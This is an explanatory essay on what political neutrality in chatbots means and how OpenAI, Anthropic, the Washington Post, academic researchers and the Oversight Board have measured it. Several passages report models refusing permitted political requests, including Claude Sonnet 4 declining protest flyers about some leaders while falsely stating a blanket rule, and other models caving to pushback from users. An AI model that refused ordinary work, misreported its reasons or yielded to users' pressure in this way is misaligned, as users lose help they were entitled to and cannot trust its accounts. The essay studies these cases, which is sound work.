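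Whether adapting to the user is unfair depends on the question. Peters sets personalised content aside as debatable, and there is little harm in showing a socialist more news about trade unions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) can separate harmless adaptation from worse kinds because it fixes some of its standards in advance. Its standard for abortion and Catalan independence is an answer between 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, whatever view the user has revealed. A liberal who gets a 4.5 and a conservative who gets a 5.5 have received different answers, but both are within the range. The audit also includes users who accept or doubt the evidence on climate change. If a chatbot played down that evidence for the doubters, they would be worse informed than other users because of their politics, though they might well be pleased with the answer.

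## What would make a chatbot politically unbiased?

A chatbot that treats every user alike can still give all of them the same one-sided answer. Judging the answer itself requires a standard for political content, and there are at least seven candidates: accuracy, equal coverage of the sides, agreement with public opinion, agreement with experts, equal treatment of mirrored requests, balance as users perceive it, and expressing no opinion.

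These standards can give different results for the same answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and it devotes 70% of its argument to reasons for a rise, which 70% of the public supports. The answer's bias is 70 − 70 = 0 points relative to public opinion, but 70 − 50 = 20 points towards a rise relative to equal coverage of two sides. The table gives other comparisons, also with invented figures.

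| Standard | Share of the argument that should favour a rise | Bias of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion in this country | 70% | 0 points |
| Public opinion in a country where 45% support a rise | 45% | +25 points |
| Opinion among economists, if 40% support a rise | 40% | +30 points |
| Equal coverage of two sides | 50% | +20 points |
| Equal coverage of three positions (raise it, keep it, abolish it) | 33% | +37 points |

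None of these figures measures whether the answer is accurate. The claim that no employer has ever cut jobs after a rise would be false even in an answer that gave each side half the space.

### Accuracy

Accuracy has the widest appeal of the seven, because people on both sides need the facts to argue well. It also doesn't depend on how many people believe a claim.

An accurate answer can still be slanted. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, points out that a writer can mislead with true statements by leaving out key facts, picking unusual examples or questioning the credibility of only some sources. For example, a chatbot could describe five studies correctly but choose only studies that found job losses. Word order can also slant an answer. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and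 colleagues, 2026) compares a sentence saying that a speech was well received but included controversial claims with one saying that it included controversial claims but was well received. Both report the same facts, but the second is more favorable to the speaker.

So accuracy is enough to rule out some answers, but not to decide between two true ones that emphasise different things or to settle the part of the question that concerns values.

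### Equal coverage

By the standard of equal coverage, a chatbot is biased if it gives one side more space or leaves a side out. John Stuart Mill thought people should hear opposing views in their most persuasive form. A user who has heard both cases can choose better.

The standard fails when the evidence clearly favours one side. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls this failure false balance and says it often comes from journalists' honest wish to be fair. Interest groups can exploit that wish, as the tobacco industry did when it set out to create doubt that smoking is harmful. A chatbot that devoted half its answer to the claim that cigarettes are safe would cover both sides equally but mislead its user.

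Many disputes also have more than two sides. On the minimum wage, people might want a large rise, a small one, different rates for different regions, no change or no minimum at all. Researchers call a model "Overton pluralistic" if it presents the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, which *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the range of views socially acceptable at a specific time.

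*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a test of this kind needs two measures:

Coverage = views that people hold and the model presents ÷ all views that people hold

Validity = views that people hold and the model presents ÷ all views that the model presents

Suppose people hold five views on the minimum wage, and a chatbot presents four views, three of which are among those five. Its coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and its validity is 3/4, or 75%. It could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, but its validity would probably fall. Both scores depend on who proposed the five views and who judged them reasonable.

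In Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues' *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), models scored only 0.35 to 0.41 for coverage, where 1 means covering every view. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), these scores had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality, so a chatbot that presents more views won't necessarily count as more neutral.

Someone still has to decide which positions an answer should include. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule based on numbers of people. If an answer has room for k positions and the population is n, any group of at least n/k people with similar views gets one of the positions. In a town of 1,000 people, if an answer had room for four positions, any 250 people who agreed would be sure of one. By design, the rule represents people rather than ideas, so it could exclude a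 correct view that only 50 people held.

### Public and expert opinion

One could instead expect a chatbot to reflect the balance of opinion among the people it serves. This standard has some democratic appeal, since nobody elected the company that built the chatbot. Surveys also make departures from it easy to measure.

However, a chatbot serves many countries at once. Stray gives the example of Nagorno-Karabakh, which Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over. Emillie de Keulenaar found that language models gave different answers about which country the territory belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Matching local opinion would require this kind of inconsistency.

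Public opinion also changes. If support for a minimum-wage rise fell from 70% to 60%, the chatbot's answer would become biased by 10 points without changing. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that any factual question may also become politicised, as climate change did. A majority can be mistaken or unjust, so a chatbot that matched its views would sometimes repeat its errors.

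Experts know the evidence better than the public does, so agreeing with them helps a chatbot avoid false balance. But their authority covers only part of a political question. Suppose 80% of economists think that raising the minimum wage would eliminate some jobs, but they divide evenly on whether the benefits would outweigh the losses. The 80% figure is good evidence about employment, but the even split mostly reflects how economists weigh gains against losses, and knowing more about labour markets doesn't make their values better than anyone else's.

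Experts may be more useful for setting rules about how to answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) used interviews with senior experts to write separate editorial standards for several kinds of request, including factual questions, questions about what the government should do, requests to argue for one side and questions with a false premise. This seems right, because a user who asks for a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage wants a speech, not a survey of opinion, while one who asks what happened to employment after an increase wants evidence. However, these rules resemble the norms of government agencies and major news outlets, so people who distrust those institutions may not accept the rules as neutral.

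### Mirrored requests

A tester can avoid deciding what the right answer is by making the same request on behalf of each side. A chatbot departs from this standard if it treats the two requests differently. Phan and colleagues paired topics such as socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and the right to bear arms, then asked models to argue for and against each.

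In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements instead. Either reply might seem reasonable alone, but the difference between them suggests a bias.

A model can pass such a test and still give poor answers. It might hedge every answer equally, or write uncritical propaganda for whichever side the user names. Phan and colleagues therefore score framing and helpfulness separately. Despite its name, their "Helpfulness Consistency" measure can miss unequal treatment, because it averages the scores of individual replies. A model that helped the left fully and the right not at all would get the same average as one that gave each side half as much help.

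The bigger difficulty is choosing the pairs. A request to argue that vaccines cause autism and a request to argue that they don't match only in wording, and a model that argued both equally well would be consistent but misleading. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so a fair critique of one could be longer than a fair critique of the other. A tester has to decide which differences between the responses are justified by the facts before treating the rest as bias.

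### Balance in the eyes of users

Researchers can also ask users whether an answer seems balanced. Harrison (2025) describes work by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users perceived a left-wing slant in several popular models. A small change to the models' instructions made many of them seem more neutral.

Stray proposes a more demanding version, called maximum equal approval. On a controversial question, the best answer is the one that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. Requiring high approval rules out answers that both sides dislike equally.

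Stray and colleagues tested this with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Participants stated their own position on each issue and rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The table gives average approval across the issues on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
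| GPT, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Grok, with no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two sides approved of Grok's answers almost equally, but both approved of the balanced answers more. In economists' terms, Grok's answers fell below the Pareto frontier, the set of answers that nobody can improve for one side without making them worse for the other.

The study shows that opponents can often accept the same answer. One participant liked an answer about the minimum wage for pointing out that a rise "can hurt people as well", which they hadn't considered. The method also doesn't need a single left-right scale, since the sides are the people who disagree about the issue.

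But both sides can approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research to establish. Strong partisans also tend to see even careful, balanced reporting as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because the other side was "wrong".

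Equal approval could also reward whichever side is harder to please. If conservatives distrusted all chatbots and gave every answer low ratings, a developer could equalise the scores only by making the answers less attractive to liberals. This problem didn't arise in this study because the two sides rated balanced answers almost equally. But a campaign group that knew how the scoring worked would have a reason to exaggerate its complaints.

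### Saying nothing

The last candidate standard is that a chatbot should express no political opinion. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer the questions in two political quizzes. A company whose chatbot is used by millions of voters has good reason not to tell them what to think, and a refusal is easy to understand.

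Keeping quiet about values is much easier to defend than keeping quiet about facts. A voter who asks how many jobs a previous rise eliminated needs an answer, even though it may affect their vote. People who learn that a policy failed should be able to think less of it. Stray argues that a chatbot trained to have no effect on anyone's opinions would have to hide good arguments or even lie to stop people changing their minds.

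### Neutral in aim, treatment or effect

People who call a chatbot neutral may mean that its makers weren't trying to help either side, or that it doesn't in fact help either side. Political philosophers have long distinguished these ideas when discussing how a state should treat its citizens' different views of how to live. As Alan Patten defines the terms in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), a state violates neutrality of aim if it adopts a policy to make one of these views more or less successful. It violates neutrality of effects if its policy makes one view more or less successful, compared with some baseline, and the state does nothing to offset this for the others.

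In an experiment that Stray describes, Yujin Potter and colleagues had people discuss politics with several language models in early 2024. Afterwards, participants of all political orientations were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers hadn't instructed the models to persuade anyone. If the models' developers hadn't meant to help Biden either, the models were neutral in aim but not in effect.

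Patten thinks neutrality of aim permits too much. A government might make one religion official to strengthen its own authority, with no wish to help that religion, and most people would still say it had taken sides. A company could likewise make its chatbot favour the governing party purely to win contracts.

Neutrality of effects has the opposite fault, because hardly any policy meets it. Even basic freedoms make it harder for unpopular ways of life to survive. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) quotes the philosopher John Rawls calling this kind of neutrality "undoubtedly impossible". A chatbot that correctly reported job losses after a rise in the minimum wage would help opponents of another rise, and it shouldn't have to invent evidence to help supporters.

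Patten prefers a third kind, neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to accommodate rival views equally. For example, suppose a town opens a field to any team that signs up. Many residents want to play softball, but so few want to play cricket that they never have enough players for a match. The town has still treated both groups equally, because each had the same right to use the field.

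For chatbots, this comes closest to equal treatment of mirrored requests. Testers don't need to know a developer's motives or predict elections, but they do need some measure of equal help, which is harder to find for arguments than for access to a field. One 200-word argument may be much stronger than another.

Patten gives neutrality significant weight but allows other considerations to outweigh it, and doesn't extend it to views that would deny other people a fair chance to live as they choose. A chatbot following the same principle could treat both sides of the minimum-wage debate equally without giving equal help to someone who wanted to stop a minority from voting.

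### Can a chatbot approximate neutrality?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no AI system can fully achieve it. The ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. The centre is also a political position, and staying silent helps whoever is already stronger. Models also learn from text and ratings by people with political views, and because their output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average could still sometimes give a biased answer.

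Some of these points prove less than Fisher and colleagues suggest. If the centre is a position, a chatbot can't become neutral by adopting it, but it can still describe the left, the right and the centre. As Patten argues, neutrality between two sides can rest on values that aren't neutral. A referee isn't biased towards either team just because they believe in fair play. Phillips-Brown's argument about search engines is harder to rebut, because the aim of answering well doesn't determine what a chatbot should prioritise.

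Fisher and colleagues accept that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible. They also adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Applies to | Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| One answer | Avoidance | It gives related information instead | The user may be frustrated or misled |
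| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and says so | The answer may still sway the user |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | Answers are less personal |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own politics | Users may become more set in their views |
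| One system | System transparency | Its developer publishes its leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems that lean different ways | Users get contradictory answers |

These techniques approximate different things. Reflective neutrality is the opposite of uniform neutrality, because it copies the user's politics instead of ignoring them. It hardly seems neutral, since a chatbot that tells socialists and conservatives what each wants to hear gives everybody one-sided answers. The transparency techniques don't make a system neutral either, but they help users allow for its leanings. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's economic and social leanings separately, as a food label lists fat and sugar.

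A chatbot can suggest a view even when it avoids stating one. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%.

Fisher and colleagues recommend choosing a technique to suit the question, and they tested whether models did so. They wanted direct answers to 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. Calling this false balance requires a political judgement that these questions need no balance, as Fisher and colleagues partly acknowledge when they describe their preferred answers as subjective.

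### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

A more radical view is that developers shouldn't try to remove a left-wing lean, because it follows from training a model well. Thilo Hagendorff makes this case in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest.
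2. Being harmless means avoiding prejudice, exclusion and other harms, and these aims belong more to the left than to the right.
3. Being honest means following the best evidence, which the far right more often rejects, for example on climate change and vaccines.
4. A model that meets its developers' aims will therefore lean left.

Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a problem are in effect arguing against alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. No published paper seems to reply to Hagendorff directly, but several provide evidence about the steps in this argument.

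The second step is doubtful because both sides want to prevent harm. Supporters of a higher minimum wage worry about people who can't live on their pay, and opponents worry about people who would lose their jobs. In the abortion debate, one side emphasises harm to women and the other harm to the unborn. Avoiding harm favours one side only after someone has decided which harms count and how much.

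Hagendorff offers evidence that left-wing governments do better on inequality, public health and peace. Much of this evidence is correlational, and even if those governments caused the better outcomes, the left could still be wrong about any particular policy. Hagendorff also cites findings that liberals are more open to new ideas and more reflective on average. These findings have even less bearing on what a chatbot should say, because an argument for a higher minimum wage isn't stronger when open-minded people make it.

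Hagendorff concedes that a conservative morality might add loyalty, authority and sanctity to harm and fairness, and that AI companies don't instruct their models to honour these. This concession makes the lean depend on which values the companies choose. Models trained on the companies' present idea of harmlessness may well lean left, but it doesn't follow that any harmless model must. Neuman warns that calling such a model unbiased would make one historical morality the neutral baseline for judging all the others.

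The lean also does not appear on every issue. When Stray and colleagues asked models whether the US Constitution should protect hate speech, most of the models' default answers won more approval from the conservative side, which thinks it should. Hagendorff, however, lists free speech among the conservative values that current training neglects.

The third step is partly right. If one side denies a well-established fact, an honest chatbot has to disagree with it, and this shouldn't count as bias by the standard of accuracy. But this would make honest models lean left in general only if it happened often enough and always in the same direction.

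Hagendorff's main evidence is the study by Fulay and colleagues. They trained reward models, which score text, to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of mostly non-political facts and three sizes of model. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing one from the left with one from the right. In 11 of the 12 combinations of fact set and model size, the left-wing statements scored higher on average. Hagendorff suggests this is probably because scientific consensus on matters such as climate and public health agrees with the liberal position.

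The results for individual topics don't fit that explanation well. Fulay and colleagues estimated a general effect of political side and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the approximate advantage of right-wing statements on that topic.

| Topic | Advantage of right-wing statements |
|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
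| Labour unions | −0.23 |

The lean was over three times as strong on labour unions as on climate change, though it should be strongest on climate change if scientific consensus explained it. Much of the dispute over unions is about values. There was almost no lean on the minimum wage, and the lean reversed on the death penalty. Basic science can't settle whether unions are good or murderers should be executed, so the reward models must have learned something besides truth. Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause, and they warn that the models may have learned quirks of the data.

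Statements that chatbots make up can lean left too. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) examined statements that four models made up when they answered questions about news articles. A classifier labelled 64% to 70% of these statements as left-leaning, and still 60% to 66% when the article leaned right. The classifier may make errors, but if it is roughly correct, a commitment to truth can't explain this part of the lean.

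Two other studies suggest that training can produce a more balanced model. One of them, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), found that one aligned model gave neutral answers with several perspectives to all 84 of its political prompts. It argues that some earlier tests may have found a left-wing lean only because they forced models to choose between fixed options. This result casts doubt on the word "inevitable", but one model doesn't show what most models do.

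Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat mirrored political requests alike. Its score for even-handed framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score on political requests rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Balance therefore didn't make the model less helpful. But helpfulness is only one of the three aims that Hagendorff starts from, and the two scores don't measure the others, honesty and harmlessness. Because the training penalised refusals, Hagendorff could still reply that the model became more balanced by helping with arguments that a harmless model would have refused to write.

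## What do tests of political slant measure, and what have they found?

The earliest tests of ChatGPT's politics used quizzes written for people. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) gave 15 of them to a version from January 2023. Fourteen classified its answers as left-leaning and one as moderate. Its answers favoured a minimum wage, more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy, and opposed the death penalty. When Rozado asked ChatGPT about its politics, it mostly claimed to have none.

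The standard in such a test is the middle of the quiz's scale, which the quiz's writer sets. A quiz full of left-wing statements that nearly everyone accepts would place most voters on the left. Because 14 quizzes placed ChatGPT on the left, the result probably wasn't due to one eccentric author, but it can't show that ChatGPT was to the left of the public.

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with opinion polls to measure how far the models departed from public opinion. Suppose 60% of people want a higher minimum wage and a model picks that answer 95% of the time. On a political quiz, the model's answer would count as left-wing, but measured against the polls, the model overstates a majority view by 35 percentage points.

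Tests like these usually make the model choose from fixed options, and Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that its answers change when it can respond freely. Forced answers still matter if a company uses a model to make decisions, but they are a poor guide to how the model will answer people's open questions.

Comparisons between models seem more reliable. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models scored markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download. Differences between models explained over 90% of the variation in scores, while question wording explained under 2%.

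### Opinions and votes

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked whether a model's answers to a questionnaire predict how it would vote on an actual proposal. Switzerland is a good place to test this because nearly all members of its National Council filled in the same election questionnaire in 2023, and citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year.

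One of the 75 questions was whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. An answer counts as 0 (no), 25 (rather no), 75 (rather yes) or 100 (yes), and a model's agreement with a party is:

Agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

If the model answers "yes" and a politician answers "rather yes", the difference is 25 and their agreement on that question is about 94. If the politician answers "no", their agreement is zero. All 66 models were to the left of parliament's centre. Their agreement tended to be highest with the Social Democrats and Greens, and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

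Barmettler then gave nine leading models official summaries of 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, which left eight. On the questionnaire, these models' answers had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party. On the referendums, their votes agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

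Barmettler suggests that the left-wing lean may not extend beyond abstract questions. That is possible, but the questionnaire and the referendums covered different proposals, so the difference in subjects could account for some of the change. GPT-5.4 may also have memorized the results from its training data, since it chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 votes. A model that has memorized results will look moderate wherever moderate parties usually win.

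Grok's votes are hard to place on any left-right scale. It voted no 45 times out of 48, rejecting 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. An average would make Grok look centrist, though it seems to have voted against change in general. Votes also varied by language. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four Swiss national languages 98% of the time, while Mistral's model did so only 50% of the time, so a single score for Mistral's model would depend on the language of the test.

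A party's size and its ideology are also easy to confuse as explanations for a model's lean. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) covers six chatbots' writing about parties and issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Their output tended to converge on the position of the Social Democrats, who are both the largest party and on the left, so the Swedish results alone can't show whether size or ideology explains the pattern. In a similar American study by Röttger and colleagues, all the models leaned towards the Democrats. Size is a weaker explanation there, since the two American parties have roughly equal support.

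### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures departures from a standard of objectivity rather than a position on a scale. It takes that standard from the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, and lists five ways to depart from it. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of bias | What a chatbot might do when a user asks about the minimum wage |
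|---|---|
| User invalidation | Put the user's phrase "job killer" in mocking quotation marks |
| User escalation | Reply to an angry user in even angrier terms |
| Personal political expression | Write "I think the minimum should rise" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Give only the case for a rise, though the user didn't ask for one side |
| Political refusal | Decline to discuss the subject without a valid reason |

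The company wrote about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics. Their wording ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative prompt is a complaint that the country "is being invaded", with a question about why the army isn't at the border. Another language model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1.

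Among the older models, o3 had a worst-case score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard did not score zero, so a score of 0.1 is closer to the best attainable result than it looks. It is still hard to interpret without knowing how a good answer scores.

The scores also don't distinguish left-wing from right-wing bias. A chatbot that gave only left-wing arguments in every answer could get the same score as one that gave only left-wing arguments in half its answers and only right-wing arguments in the other half. The test supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 follows the company's rules on objectivity better than earlier models did. It provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT leans left, except that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more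 than strongly charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias. Those replies include recipes, homework and computer code. If one reply in 1,000 were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in a tenth of the political replies. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The test also left out replies that rely on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

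### Anthropic's mirrored requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses equal treatment as its standard, meaning that Claude should give opposing views equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company also wants Claude to pass what it calls the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support.

The test uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics. These include requests for a persuasive essay, a funny story and the research behind a position. A chatbot that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

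Anthropic treats the small differences among the top four as insignificant, which seems right. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 also needs some caution, because Claude ran with its usual standing instructions, which ask for even-handedness, while GPT-5 had none. Gemini also had none, but it came first.

A second set of scores gives the share of replies that acknowledged the other side, which was 46% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Grok 4. These low figures are compatible with the high scores for even-handedness, because a model can write two equally one-sided essays. A reader who sees only one of those essays may see no mention of the opposing case.

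Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, including of its own replies. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on 92% of individual verdicts about even-handedness. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The machine graders were consistent with each other, but they could share the same mistakes. Sakhawat and colleagues found that language models often labelled neutral news articles left-leaning, and correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left content and 2% of far-right content. Comparing two essays using detailed instructions may be easier than classifying news in this way.

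GPT-5 and Claude had the same written instructions for grading, but they sometimes applied different standards of even-handedness, one requiring equal substance and the other just an equally neutral tone. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude failed such pairs because one side had received no real help.

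### Slant as users see it

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left.

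The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive than the Republicans' because the hostile media effect could explain why Republicans saw a slant against their own side in all eight companies' models, but not why Democrats saw the same left-wing slant in seven. Users rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least, with OpenAI's perceived slant four times as strong as Google's. They rated the models from Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, the second most slanted.

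Raters judged one answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba to be left-leaning. It argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Raters can point to what that answer omits, but on other questions they may be reacting to a true statement they dislike. All the raters were in the United States, so the study measures how far answers are from what Americans in 2025 regarded as the middle.

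### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions designed by researchers and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the model versions.

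| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer, so the Post must have used about 30 questions. That is enough to distinguish GPT-5.5 from Gemini, but Grok's apparent lean to the left depends on just two answers.

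The Post's standard, that an answer should include both sides, gives odd results when one side has little support. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. According to The Decoder, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the American economy. Only Gemini's answer therefore counted as balanced, although many conservatives would presumably also reject conquest. The Decoder also objects that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

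Still, Google did better than xAI, and xAI better than OpenAI, in the Post's test, Anthropic's test and the ratings by users, even though the standards and the models differed. This consistency is some evidence of a real difference between the companies' products.

Models rank differently when users push back. In a benchmark by the AI company Vetto, simulated users of varying politics put sustained pressure on a model, which passes if it holds its position and avoids endorsing theirs. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time on a first attempt, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. A company's own benchmark deserves some caution, but the result doesn't contradict the earlier ranking, because Gemini could present both sides when first asked and then give way to a user who keeps arguing.

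### Why do OpenAI and the Post seem to disagree?

OpenAI reported that bias was infrequent and mild, but eight months later the Post reported that most answers were one-sided. The results differ partly because of how each scored the answers. Both treat one-sided coverage as a fault, but OpenAI averages how serious the faults are, while the Post counts the answers that have one. Suppose a chatbot gives only the case for a higher minimum wage in each of 100 answers, and a grader scores this as a small fault, 0.1. OpenAI's method would give an average of 0.1, which sounds low, while the Post's would count 100% of the answers as one-sided.

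The Post's instructions explain much more. A critic of its method repeated the test on two of the models, got similar results with the original instructions, and then removed those instructions in stages. In the last stage, the critic also dropped questions on fringe positions, keeping only those on which at least 30% of Democrats took the left-leaning side and at least 30% of Republicans took the right-leaning side.

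| Version of the test | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's original | 80% | 43% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions on style at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, the share fell by 64 points. Changing the instructions accounts for 46 of these and changing the questions for the other 18, at least when the changes are made in that order. A model limited to 30 words can be expected to leave out the other side often, but Gemini included both sides under the same limit, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

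The models' share of the gap is harder to estimate. OpenAI tested GPT-5 and the Post tested GPT-5.5, and a newer model can be better or worse. To separate the effect of the model from that of the test, someone would have to run both tests on both models.

The critic also had language models apply a stricter test to the last set of answers, checking whether an answer favoured one side even after presenting both. About 81% of GPT-5.5's answers included both sides, but about 73% showed at least some preference for the left. For Claude Opus 4.8, 100% included both sides and about 30% showed such a preference. GPT-5.5's answers therefore usually meet a standard that only requires presenting both sides, but usually fail one that also requires not favouring either.

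No further testing can decide between those two reports. A test can show that one model presents both sides more often than another, or that a new version takes sides less than the old one, but it can't show how far a model is from being unbiased until someone chooses what an unbiased answer would contain. Anthropic acknowledges in its post that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that very different measures might give quite different results.

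These figures also date quickly because they describe particular versions of models, which companies update or replace within months. The newest model in the Post's test was already different from the newest in OpenAI's test.

### Leaders whom chatbots decline to criticise

Some slants have little to do with left and right. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board tested ten models on their willingness to criticise governments. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The standard is equal willingness across all ten places, and the Board bases it on international human rights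 law, which gives political criticism strong protection.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but the rates differed greatly between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
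| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals included the false statement that it does not produce such material about any political leader. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of a refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

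The Board, which sent its requests from Australia, concludes that the models apply repressive laws to people outside their jurisdiction. But each request for a flyer began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have taken the user to be there and at risk of prison. Consistent with this, the models refused flyers more often than limericks, and many refusals mentioned safety. Concern for the user doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan, however, where criticising the president is legal. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five requests for flyers against Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and across all the models Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places.

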